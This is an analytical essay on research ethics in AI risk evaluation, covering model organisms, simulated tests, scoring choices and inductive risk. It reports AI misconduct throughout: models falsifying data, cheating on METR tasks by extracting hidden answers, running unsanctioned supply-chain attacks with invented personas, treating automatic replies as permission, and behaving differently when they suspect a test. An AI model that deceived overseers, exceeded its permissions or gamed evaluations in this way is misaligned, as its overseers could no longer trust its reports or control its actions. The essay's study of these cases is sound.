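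A reviewer can also be too quick to insist on a safer study. Almost any study has a safer alternative if its purpose is as broad as "improving security", but the alternative may answer a less useful question or never find a funder. Gigi Gronvall warns that barriers to research have left gaps in what scientists know about H5N1. In the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), she adds that stopping a line of research in the United States won't stop someone from pursuing it elsewhere. Refusing a study therefore has a downside too, because somebody later makes decisions without the knowledge it would have produced.

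How much is lost depends on which research the barrier stops. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, a reply to virologists who defend gain-of-function work, points out that the best-known successes of such work, including some COVID-19 vaccines, came from experiments that nobody considered dangerous. It finds that no experiment that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen led to a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and adds that these experiments did not prevent COVID-19. Approved products are a narrow measure, since a finding could also help officials decide which viruses to watch. Still, the reply is compatible with Gronvall's warning, because a barrier stops a lot of harmless and useful work if it covers a whole subject, but perhaps very little if it covers only the riskiest designs. The university's board therefore has more reason to ask the team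 to change its design than to turn down the topic.

### Model organisms and the comparison with pathogens

Critics compare model organisms to laboratory-made viruses. In their view, a researcher who trains a model to be better at deceiving people is literally doing gain-of-function research. Like the virologists, the researcher creates the danger to study it and promises that the knowledge will help people prepare.

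Defenders reply that a new pandemic virus might never exist if no laboratory made it, whereas AI developers are likely to produce deceptive or disobedient models anyway as they train more capable ones. On this view, a small deceptive model in a laboratory adds very little danger and gives researchers a chance to find a remedy before they need one.

There is some evidence that harmful traits appear without anyone planning them. Apollo Research gave commercial models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. OpenAI presumably never meant to build a model that falsifies data, but it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Its successor, Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt described the harm false labels would do.

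But the reply applies only to traits that would arise anyway. Few people expect ordinary training to produce a model whose goal is to cause as much suffering as possible. A researcher who built one to test a detector would add a new danger, as the critics say. Such a model might be no more likely to escape than a deceptive one, but studying it would do much less good.

The reply that such a model would be made anyway also leaves out when it would be made and who would control it. A company might produce a deceptive model in two years, keep it on its own servers and correct it once somebody noticed. A team that posts the weights of such a model today gives it to everybody. The reply is therefore a much stronger defence of creating a model organism than of releasing one.

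A study that adds no risk may still teach nothing. Researchers can get a weak model to outwit its overseer by choosing a very weak overseer. A powerful model might misbehave for different reasons, or not at all, and then a fix developed on the weak model would not help. Defenders answer that a working example persuades people far more than a theoretical argument does, and that it gives researchers something to test their methods on. Such tests are more informative when a method fails than when it works. If a detector can't find a trait that researchers planted, it probably won't find one that nobody knows about. If it does find the planted trait, it may only have learned to recognise planted traits.

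The safer-alternative test helps to sort these studies. Some commercial models already falsify data, so researchers could learn how often this happens and what it looks like by studying those models, without creating anything new. To learn which kind of training causes it, however, they need to train otherwise identical models with and without the suspected cause. Making a model organism is then hard to avoid, and the remaining question is how capable it has to be. A team that wants to train a leading model to deceive people should be able to say what it would learn that it couldn't learn from a small one. Somebody outside the team should judge the answer, because the people who choose this kind of work are probably the ones who worry about it least.

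### A realistic test without the real world

A more realistic test usually gives researchers more information, but it can also do more harm. In the earlier example, suppose the company could replace its risky test with a closed simulation that can't hurt outsiders but catches only 80% of dangerous models. At a 20% chance of danger, the simulation is worth $3.6 million before costs, compared with $5.4 million for the risky test. The risky test's extra information is worth $1.8 million, but its expected harm is $2 million, so the simulation is slightly better. If a dangerous model would do $150 million of damage instead of $100 million, the extra information would be worth $2.8 million, and the risky test would be better.

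AISI faced such a choice after its July 2026 tests, in which agents with live internet access targeted real people. In September, it used a full simulation instead to test whether GPT-6 Astra would behave as badly. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install.

AISI's paper *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which Astra got a difficult hacking exercise. In the exercise, earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident, but other language models wrote the response to every command. Most runs started partway through, with a summary of previous work like those that long-running agents use when they run out of room for the full record. This let the researchers imitate a long task without running all of it and control what the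 model knew. Language models graded the runs, and people checked the grading.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented people to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. As in July, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

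In an earlier round of the test, a small change to the instructions greatly reduced misbehavior. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). At that rate, 1,000 runs would still produce about four incidents on average. The rate rose from 12% to 29.2% in the final round, after AISI made the simulation more realistic, but the rounds may have differed in other ways, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of realism.

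### What would live access have added?

With live access, AISI could have learned whether the attacks would work. In the simulation, a language model played the developer who reviews the malicious code, and the model may be easier or harder to fool than a person. Real websites also try to stop automated programs from opening accounts. But researchers could study both obstacles more safely by recruiting developers who agree to take part and by running their own copy of a website with the same checks.

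In some ways, the simulation was better suited to AISI's main question, which was whether the model would try. The researchers could repeat the same situation hundreds of times and change one sentence of the instructions, which nobody could responsibly do to real developers. They could also compare models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later AISI study, put several models through simulated challenges and found that most of them sometimes took unsanctioned actions, Mythos 5 most often. Mythos 5 had also behaved worst on the live internet in July. This is encouraging evidence that the simulation predicts real behaviour, but it isn't independent, because AISI modelled its scenarios on what had happened in July.

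The same study looked at why models held back. Some reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while others gave up because of practical obstacles. A model that stops only because an attack is difficult may go ahead once it has better tools, so two models with the same score can differ in how dangerous they are. AISI treats these results as only indicative because many transcripts mixed several reasons. Still, a researcher would have learned no more about the models' reasons from a live connection.

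Researchers can also test a model's skill without internet access. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that it ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The test was unrealistic in other ways. Nobody was defending the network, it had no real users or cloud services, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI could correct most of these faults inside a closed network, for example by employing people to play the defenders, and connecting the network to the internet would have corrected none of them.

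### When a model recognises the test

The main objection to relying on simulations is that models increasingly suspect they are in one. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. The rate for GPT-5.5 at the lower setting was 27.7%.

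This can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, which makes it look safer than it is. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. A model may also look more dangerous than it is, if it attacks because it thinks the victims are imaginary. AISI acknowledges that if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged its targets to be simulated, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

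But models also make the opposite mistake. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that during Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that it was on the live internet and noted that its actions would be a real attack. It then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. A model that attacks whenever it thinks the victims are imaginary is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real victims for imaginary ones. For such a model, a high score in a simulation is a warning even if the model recognized that it was in a simulation.

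The same case shows why a live connection wouldn't solve the problem. The result depends on whether the model believes the situation is real, and Mythos 5 believed it was in a test while it attacked real systems. Researchers can make a simulation more convincing without exposing anyone. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the last step of each, and used another model to imitate the tools' responses. A judge that compared each new version with the original picked the new one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, far below Apollo's figures, although the tasks and methods were too different for a strict comparison.

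Test recognition therefore weakens the evidence from simulations, especially when a model behaves well, but does little to strengthen the case for live access. A better argument for live access is that simulations mostly reveal what their designers thought to look for. AISI built its September test around attacks it had already seen on the internet, and concedes that finding entirely new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem. Without the July incident, it might not have known what to simulate. But before researchers create new opportunities for harm, they can look for surprises in records of ordinary use and past tests, as Anthropic did when it searched its old evaluation runs.

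The university team does not need this extra realism from the internet. It is testing whether an agent can steal a file from a mock network, and everything the agent has to attack is already on that network. If the team wants a more realistic result, it could ask a colleague to play the company's security officer.

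## Finding the value judgements in the study's design

Suppose the university team runs its agent 100 times, and the agent steals the file in 30 of the runs. In 20 of those 30, it used a shortcut that the researchers had accidentally left in the mock network. The team could count the shortcut as a success and report 30%, or count it as a failure and report 10%. It could also drop those 20 runs and report 10 successes out of 80, which is 12.5%. All three figures come from the same logs. The team's choice should depend on what it wants to know, and partly on whether it would rather risk needlessly alarming small companies about the agent or falsely reassuring them.

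A choice like this is a value judgement because it depends on what matters, and how much, as well as on what happened. Every study design involves value judgements, and making them isn't dishonest. But the board needs to find them because they affect both how dangerous the study is and what it will seem to prove.

### Eight choices to look for

| Choice | How it can change the finding | How it can change the risk |
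|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A model may help a novice a lot and an expert hardly at all | A study of expert attackers needs stronger tools and produces more sensitive results |
| Tasks | A model may do well on written questions about work that its users can't carry out | Hazardous questions are worse to leak, and impossible tasks can push an agent out of bounds |
| Elicitation effort | Too little effort makes a capable model look harmless | More effort produces prompts and tools that other people could use |
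| Safeguards on or off | A test with them on measures the product, and a test with them off measures the model underneath | Switching them off removes a barrier to accidents |
| Comparison group | AI help looks larger beside a person with no resources than beside one with the internet | Each extra group means more people handling the material |
| Scoring | Cheating and partial progress may or may not count | A score for every step tells readers which steps hold an attacker back |
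| Threshold | The same figure can pass one test and fail another | Demanding more certainty means more runs, each with some chance of an accident |
| Words used for the result | "We found no effect" is easy to read as "there is no effect" | An alarming headline can attract people who want to do harm |

The threat model should determine several of the other design choices. If the team fears a beginner with an ordinary account, it should test beginners, leave the safeguards on and compare the results with what beginners can do using a search engine. If it fears a government with a stolen copy of the model, it should test experts with the safeguards off. A reviewer has reason to be suspicious if a study's threat model is a well-funded attacker but its participants are students.

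The choice of comparison group can change the message drawn from the same data. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices who used language models did much better than those who didn't. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. But they often did worse than the models did alone. Someone who reads only the first two comparisons will conclude that AI turns novices into experts. The third suggests that the novices made the models' results worse.

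### When a model cheats

The scoring method greatly affected the results when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

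| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Whether the model looks ordinary or extraordinary therefore depends on the scoring rule.

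METR's usual rule of scoring cheating as zero makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model can do a long piece of work as asked. It may understate the model's skill, though, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's skill at ordinary programming. But finding a hidden weakness in a test is also a skill, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to cheat on a test. A reviewer worried about sandbox escapes would want to know about the cheating, which a score of zero hides.

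Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the choice was less neutral than it sounds. The missing data is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. This is a sensible way to handle a broken measurement, but anyone who doubts the conclusion should examine that evidence rather than argue about hours. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

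The choice of words matters here too. METR calls it reassuring that OpenAI noticed and shared cases of the model cheating and hiding its misbehaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Someone else could call the same incidents alarming. Counting incidents can't settle the disagreement, because a low count could mean that the model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR says that telling these apart would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

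### What the testers are told

METR also believes that the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar effect in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It reviews 228 exercises and methods and finds that the instructions differed in 13 ways. Their length ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some defined harm in detail while others left the testers to decide what counted.

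The team then ran an experiment in which one AI model attacked four others and a copy of itself. The researchers kept the attacker and its method the same but used 45 versions of its instructions. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable attempts as successes or failures. The kind of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as which model was attacked. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31. If an attack worked 17% of the time, these shifts would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%.

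A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model. Two companies could report different rates for equally safe models because one asked its testers about physical harm and the other about psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues say that nobody can interpret a success rate published without its instructions. That is fair for a single rate published alone, but a little too strong in general, because a large gap between two models would still be informative if both faced the same undisclosed instructions.

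The researchers can be fairly confident about the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, because they assigned these themselves. The evidence is weaker for other features, such as whether the instructions defined harm. These came with the five real documents the researchers started from, so other differences between the documents may have caused some of the apparent effects. The idea of a framing effect comes from psychology, but this experiment had no human testers, who might respond differently.

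Publishing the prompts makes a result easier to interpret but may also help an attacker. Feffer and colleagues suggest that when the exact text is too risky to publish, researchers can describe its features, such as its length and whether it gave examples. If the board asked the university team to withhold its prompts, the team could do this and still report how many versions it tried, what it told the agent about forbidden methods, and whether it chose the final version because that version had the highest success rate.

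### How many alliances equal a nuclear strike?

A score that combines several kinds of harm needs a weight for each. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of a language model play the leaders of eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the leaders chose from 27 actions, and the researchers gave points for each choice.

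| Kind of action | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | Start peace talks | −2 |
| Status quo | Wait | 0 |
| Posturing | Form an alliance | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | Impose trade restrictions | 12 |
| Violent escalation | Invade | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | Launch a nuclear attack | 60 |

The team based the points on the estimated harm to people and international relations and on the risk of retaliation. They widened the gaps between successive categories because each step up seemed worse than the last. On this scale, one nuclear attack counts the same as 15 new alliances. Hardly anyone would consider those equivalent, but no experiment could reveal the correct number.

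Other researchers have chosen very different numbers. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which simulates nuclear crises, gives 450 points to limited nuclear use and 1,000 to an attack on a capital and other population centres. Rivera and colleagues gave 60 to both a tactical strike and a full nuclear attack. The two scales differ in other ways, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but Rivera and colleagues' scale suggests an alternative to try.

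Suppose a violent action counted for 100 points instead of 28 and a nuclear action for 1,000 instead of 60. Anyone can calculate the new scores, because Rivera and colleagues published the average number of each kind of action per simulation. The published score is an average per nation per day, so the total for each simulation is divided by 112 (eight nations times 14 days). In the scenario that begins with an invasion, the model Llama-2-Chat took an average of 10.9 violent actions and 0.4 nuclear actions per simulation. The new weights add 10.9 × 72 ÷ 112, or about 7.0 points, for the violent actions and 0.4 × 940 ÷ 112, or about 3.4 points, for the nuclear actions, which raises the model's score from 5.5 to 15.9.

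| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Published score | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 21.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.7 | 0 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 10.9 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 15.9 |

Llama-2-Chat goes from the lowest score to the second highest, although its behaviour hasn't changed. GPT-4's published score was twice Llama-2-Chat's, even though GPT-4 committed far less violence. About three-quarters of GPT-4's score, net of points for de-escalation, came from posturing. GPT-4 also took about three times as many actions, including messages, and the score adds actions up instead of averaging them.

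The new weights aren't necessarily better. They make a score depend heavily on very rare events, since an average of 0.4 nuclear actions per simulation is only four actions across ten simulations. Rivera and colleagues also looked beyond their scores to the violent acts themselves, and so described GPT-4 as one of the models most averse to escalation and Llama-2 as one of the most prone to it. Someone who quoted only the average score from the invasion scenario would have concluded the opposite. The paper includes their weights and counts, along with results under two other scoring systems.

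Newer studies show that other choices matter just as much. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated a simpler version of the experiment with one small model. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%, and telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are "premature".

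Elbaum and Panter's results are good evidence that escalation depends on how people use a model. The original study tested models with roughly their default settings, and Elbaum and Panter tested one with careful instructions, so each study's design involved an assumption about who would use the model. Whether the remaining escalation is acceptable is a separate judgement. The scores still rose during the 14 days, and the team ran each version only ten times. The game also doesn't measure whether a nation achieves its aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a leader who gave in to every demand could get an excellent score.

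*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided severity weights. It asked eight recent models to recommend one of several fixed options in expert-written scenarios, and reported how often each model chose each option. Its headline figure for crises is the share of answers that recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons, which ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

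Grouping nuclear threats with nuclear use is another value judgement, and it affects which model looks worst. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%. An official who thinks threats can prevent wars would worry more about Gemini, while one who fears that threats start wars would worry more about GLM.

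Some of the variation was noise. When the researchers put the same question to the same model five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. The country also mattered, as seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. Researchers who ask each question once, about one country, could easily mistake an effect of the study's design for a trait of the model. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating questions, shuffling the options, varying the countries and checking whether the options leave out answers that models would otherwise give.

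### A trial that found no significant effect

The laboratory trial that found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models is a harder case, because readers can accept all its numbers and still disagree about the conclusion. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to teach themselves a series of laboratory tasks. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading AI models with their safety filters off. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

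Nine successes are too few to reveal much about whether AI helped the novices, though a headline could fairly say that it gave them no significant help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates the team actually found without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers did the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But other versions of the model gave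 broadly similar overall estimates.

Even the planned analysis involved choices that affect the conclusion. With everyone included, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded at growing human cells, one of the core tasks. That difference is just short of statistically significant by the usual standard (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference is significant (*P* = 0.025). Including everyone is normally safer, because people may drop out for reasons connected with the help they received. But a determined attacker wouldn't drop out, so the second comparison may fit the threat model better.

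The team also lowered the quantity of virus required to pass the production task to a fifth of the original figure. They did this after the trial but before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have picked a figure that favoured one group. A reviewer should accept changes made this way far more readily than changes made by people who have seen the results.

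Zhang and colleagues' novices gained much more from AI than Hong's did, but the two trials don't contradict each other because they tested different tasks. Zhang's novices answered questions and wrote code, whereas Hong's had to keep cells alive and handle liquids. Safeguards can't easily explain the gap, since Hong's participants used models without safety filters and gained less, while most of Zhang's reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Zhang's trial fits a threat model in which the attacker mainly lacks knowledge, and Hong's fits one in which the attacker also lacks practical skill.

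People who understood the laboratory trial well drew different lessons from it. Active Site ran the trial, and its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* takes the result as some assurance that AI had no large effect, while noting signs of modest help. In a post for METR (2026), one of the organisers says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also warns that such trials might understate what AI can do, since many participants may be slow to learn how to use it well. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

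Deciding how large an effect must be to cause alarm is also a judgement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Hong's interval makes a fivefold effect very unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025, but it is easily compatible with a twofold effect.

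### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers have a general argument that disagreements of this kind can't be purely scientific. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He said we should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Since judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, he concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

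This is the argument from inductive risk, and a short calculation makes it precise. Suppose an official must either treat a dangerous capability as present, and take precautions, or treat it as absent. Let *p* be the probability that it is present. A false alarm costs *C*, and a miss costs *L*. Treating the capability as present has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the precautions are wasted if it is absent. Treating it as absent has an expected cost of *pL*. The official should treat it as present when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

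p > C / (C + L)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the official's confidence threshold is 1%. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the factual question is the same.

In the earlier example of the company with a $10 million safeguard, a false alarm wasted $10 million. A miss did $100 million of damage but saved the cost of the safeguard, so it left the company $90 million worse off than adding the safeguard would have. The threshold was therefore 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. The company should have released the model without the safeguard if it had a 5% chance of being dangerous, but added the safeguard if the chance was 20%.

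Hong's trial gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps novices at all. It doesn't report the probability that AI at least doubles their success on a typical task, but a rough calculation from its interval gives about 13%, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The verdicts then depend on the downsides of each choice.

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Does AI help at all? (85.5%) | Does AI at least double success? (about 13%) |
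|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% | Treat as true | Treat as true |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | Treat as true | Treat as false |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Treat as true | Treat as false |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | Treat as false | Treat as false |

Two people who agree completely about the evidence can still differ on whether to act as though AI doubles a novice's success. Someone who fears a pandemic far more than an unnecessary precaution should do so, while someone who mainly fears holding back useful science can reasonably act as though it doesn't.

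The usual standard for statistical significance also guards more against false alarms than against missed effects. It limits the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist to about 5%. Hong's trial used that standard, but had a 64% chance of missing an effect that doubled the odds of success. That balance may be acceptable when the result will only appear in a textbook, but it is odd for a study of catastrophic misuse. Nobody chose it; it arose because fewer people finished the trial than the team had expected.

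The formula assumes two options, but an official can usually take precautions gradually or ask for another study. A less burdensome precaution makes a false alarm less harmful and so lowers the threshold. The METR post recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because building them takes months. A company might sensibly begin work at a 5% probability of danger and wait for 30% before imposing safeguards that sometimes block legitimate scientists. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a capability is present "for all purposes".

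### Could scientists leave the values to somebody else?

The best-known objection to Rudner starts from that point. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He noted that people may use one finding to make many decisions with different stakes. A batch of vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, and a scientist can't pick one standard of proof that suits both. On this view, Hong and colleagues should publish "85.5%" and leave the verdict to officials.

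Reporting a probability is more useful than reporting a bare verdict, and it lets readers apply their own thresholds, but it doesn't remove the researchers' judgements, because they made many of them before they had a probability to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas discussed a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about how many showed tumours. Someone had to classify each doubtful slide before anyone could calculate a cancer risk, and routinely calling doubtful slides healthy would make dioxin look safer.

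METR's test is a modern case of the same problem. Suppose an official asks for the probability that GPT-5.6 Sol can do tasks that take a person more than 40 hours. If cheating counts as failure, 40 hours is the top of the confidence interval, which suggests a probability of perhaps 2% or 3% (reading the interval loosely). If cheating counts as success, the probability is very high. The official can't avoid the value judgement by asking for a probability, because each probability depends on a decision about what counts as success.

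Researchers can also hedge by giving a range wide enough to cover every reasonable choice, instead of a single figure. This works well for Hong's trial, where a range from slight harm to a two-and-a-half-fold benefit rules out the most frightening possibilities. But for METR, the range for the time horizon would be 5 to 11,400 hours, which is almost certainly right but so wide that it is almost useless. Scientists who say nothing definite still affect what happens, because officials have to decide anyway and may rely on rumours or a company's own claims.

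A second objection is that scientists have no special moral expertise. A biologist's training does not teach her how much an outbreak matters compared with a delayed medicine, and nobody elected her to decide. Researchers who study dangerous AI may also worry about it more than most people do, while those who work for AI companies have reasons to worry less. Either group could impose its own priorities on the public through an obscure scoring rule.

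Douglas replies that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. An engineer can know that a bridge calls for more care than a garden shed without training in philosophy. This shows that scientists must consider the consequences, but not that they weigh them well. The objection therefore counts against letting researchers make large choices alone and in secret. It counts much less against letting them make choices at all, since an official can't classify 20,000 attempts for the team. A sensible division is for researchers to make the detailed choices and disclose the important ones, and for somebody answerable to the public to decide how much risk to accept.

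Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a person demands before acting, but may not serve as evidence. Fear of a pandemic can justify acting on a 13% chance that AI doubles a novice's success, but it can't justify raising that estimate to 40%. Douglas uses this distinction to answer the worry that, if values may affect conclusions, an activist could declare every model dangerous and a company could declare every model safe.

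The distinction is sound, but outsiders often can't easily tell whether a researcher has respected it. Someone who tries ten sets of severity weights and publishes the most frightening result has used a value as evidence, even though each set looks defensible. Researchers can best guard against this by making such choices before they see the results. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before participants began work and their analysis plan before they learned who had used AI.

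### What the board should ask for

The board should ask the university team to write down its main choices before the first run: what sort of attacker it has in mind, whether a shortcut counts as success, how long it will spend improving its prompts, and which result would lead a small company to act. The team should also choose a comparison, such as a computing student with the same hacking tools and no AI model. Without one, a 30% success rate might mean only that the mock network is easy to steal from.

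Then the team should test how much its conclusion depends on the choices that reasonable people would dispute. If small companies should replace their old software whether the agent succeeds in 10% of runs or 30%, the scoring rule hardly matters, and the board needn't spend time on it. If the advice would change, the paper should give both figures in its summary.

Many of these tests add no danger, because the researchers can do them with existing results. METR, for example, scored one set of attempts in three ways without running the model again. Testing more elicitation or different safeguards takes new runs, each of which could go wrong, so the board should ask for those only when they could change a decision. The board also can't ask for every combination, since eight choices with only two options each would give 256 versions of the study, too many for readers to absorb. Testing two or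 three of the most doubtful choices is usually enough.

The summary's wording should match the strength of the result. "Nine of 153 novices finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds" is less memorable than "AI doesn't help make viruses", but much harder to misuse. Frightening results need the same care, because a model that recommends a nuclear threat in a multiple-choice test hasn't threatened anybody and might answer differently if asked again.

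Officials, funders and boards should be most careful when they use a doubtful finding to restrict the research that could check it. If a government had seen AI models beat virologists on written tests in early 2025 and responded by banning trials of whether AI helps novices, it would have prevented the trial that later led some experts to lower their estimates. Such a false alarm can last indefinitely, because the restriction stops anyone from discovering the mistake. Checking needn't be expensive by the field's standards. The METR post puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, between its figures for two leading sets of biology questions.

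A company could also cite the same trial as proof that its models are harmless and refuse to let anyone test the next one, even though the trial covered only novices and models that are now old. In both cases, someone treats a contestable result as settled and makes it harder to contest.

Officials need not wait for certainty. If a mistake could kill many people, the formula supports acting on a small probability, and some checks may be too dangerous to run. But the harm of a false alarm should then include the loss of any knowledge that the restriction would prevent researchers from gaining, which raises the threshold for acting. A restriction needs less evidence to justify it if it leaves a safe way to check the finding, such as letting an independent team reanalyse the existing data or repeat the test in a closed environment, because less of that knowledge is lost.

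## Deciding when the risk justifies a restriction

The board now has rough estimates of how much the university team's prompts could improve an attacker's chances, how likely the agent is to escape, and what the study is worth. Careful people could disagree about whether those estimates justify a restriction, so the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. The study will probably go ahead if opponents must show that it is dangerous, but it may never start if the team must first show that it is safe.

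### Who has to prove the case?

Many scientists favour a presumption of free inquiry, under which anyone who wants to restrict a study has to show that it would do serious harm. They often argue that free inquiry produces useful results because nobody can predict which open question will lead to a cure. Evans (2020), in *Dual-Use and Infectious Disease Research*, considers this a weak argument for the presumption. Physicists have made rapid progress inside closed, classified communities, so a government could accept the argument and still impose secrecy wherever research can progress in secret. He finds it more promising to argue that scientists' freedom to choose their own questions is valuable for its own sake and may derive from freedom of speech and inquiry.

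Some scientists want hardly any exceptions. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) cites mathematicians who, when asked whether they would publish an algorithm that breaks encryption, typically reply that they would do so immediately because it is their right. Freedom of speech covers that case better than the university team's, because a right to publish an algorithm doesn't include a right to run an agent that might break into a stranger's server. Even for publication, the presumption may be weaker now. At the National Academies' 2025 workshop, the biologist Michael Imperiale questioned whether total openness should still be the default, since dangerous work now costs less and many more people can do it.

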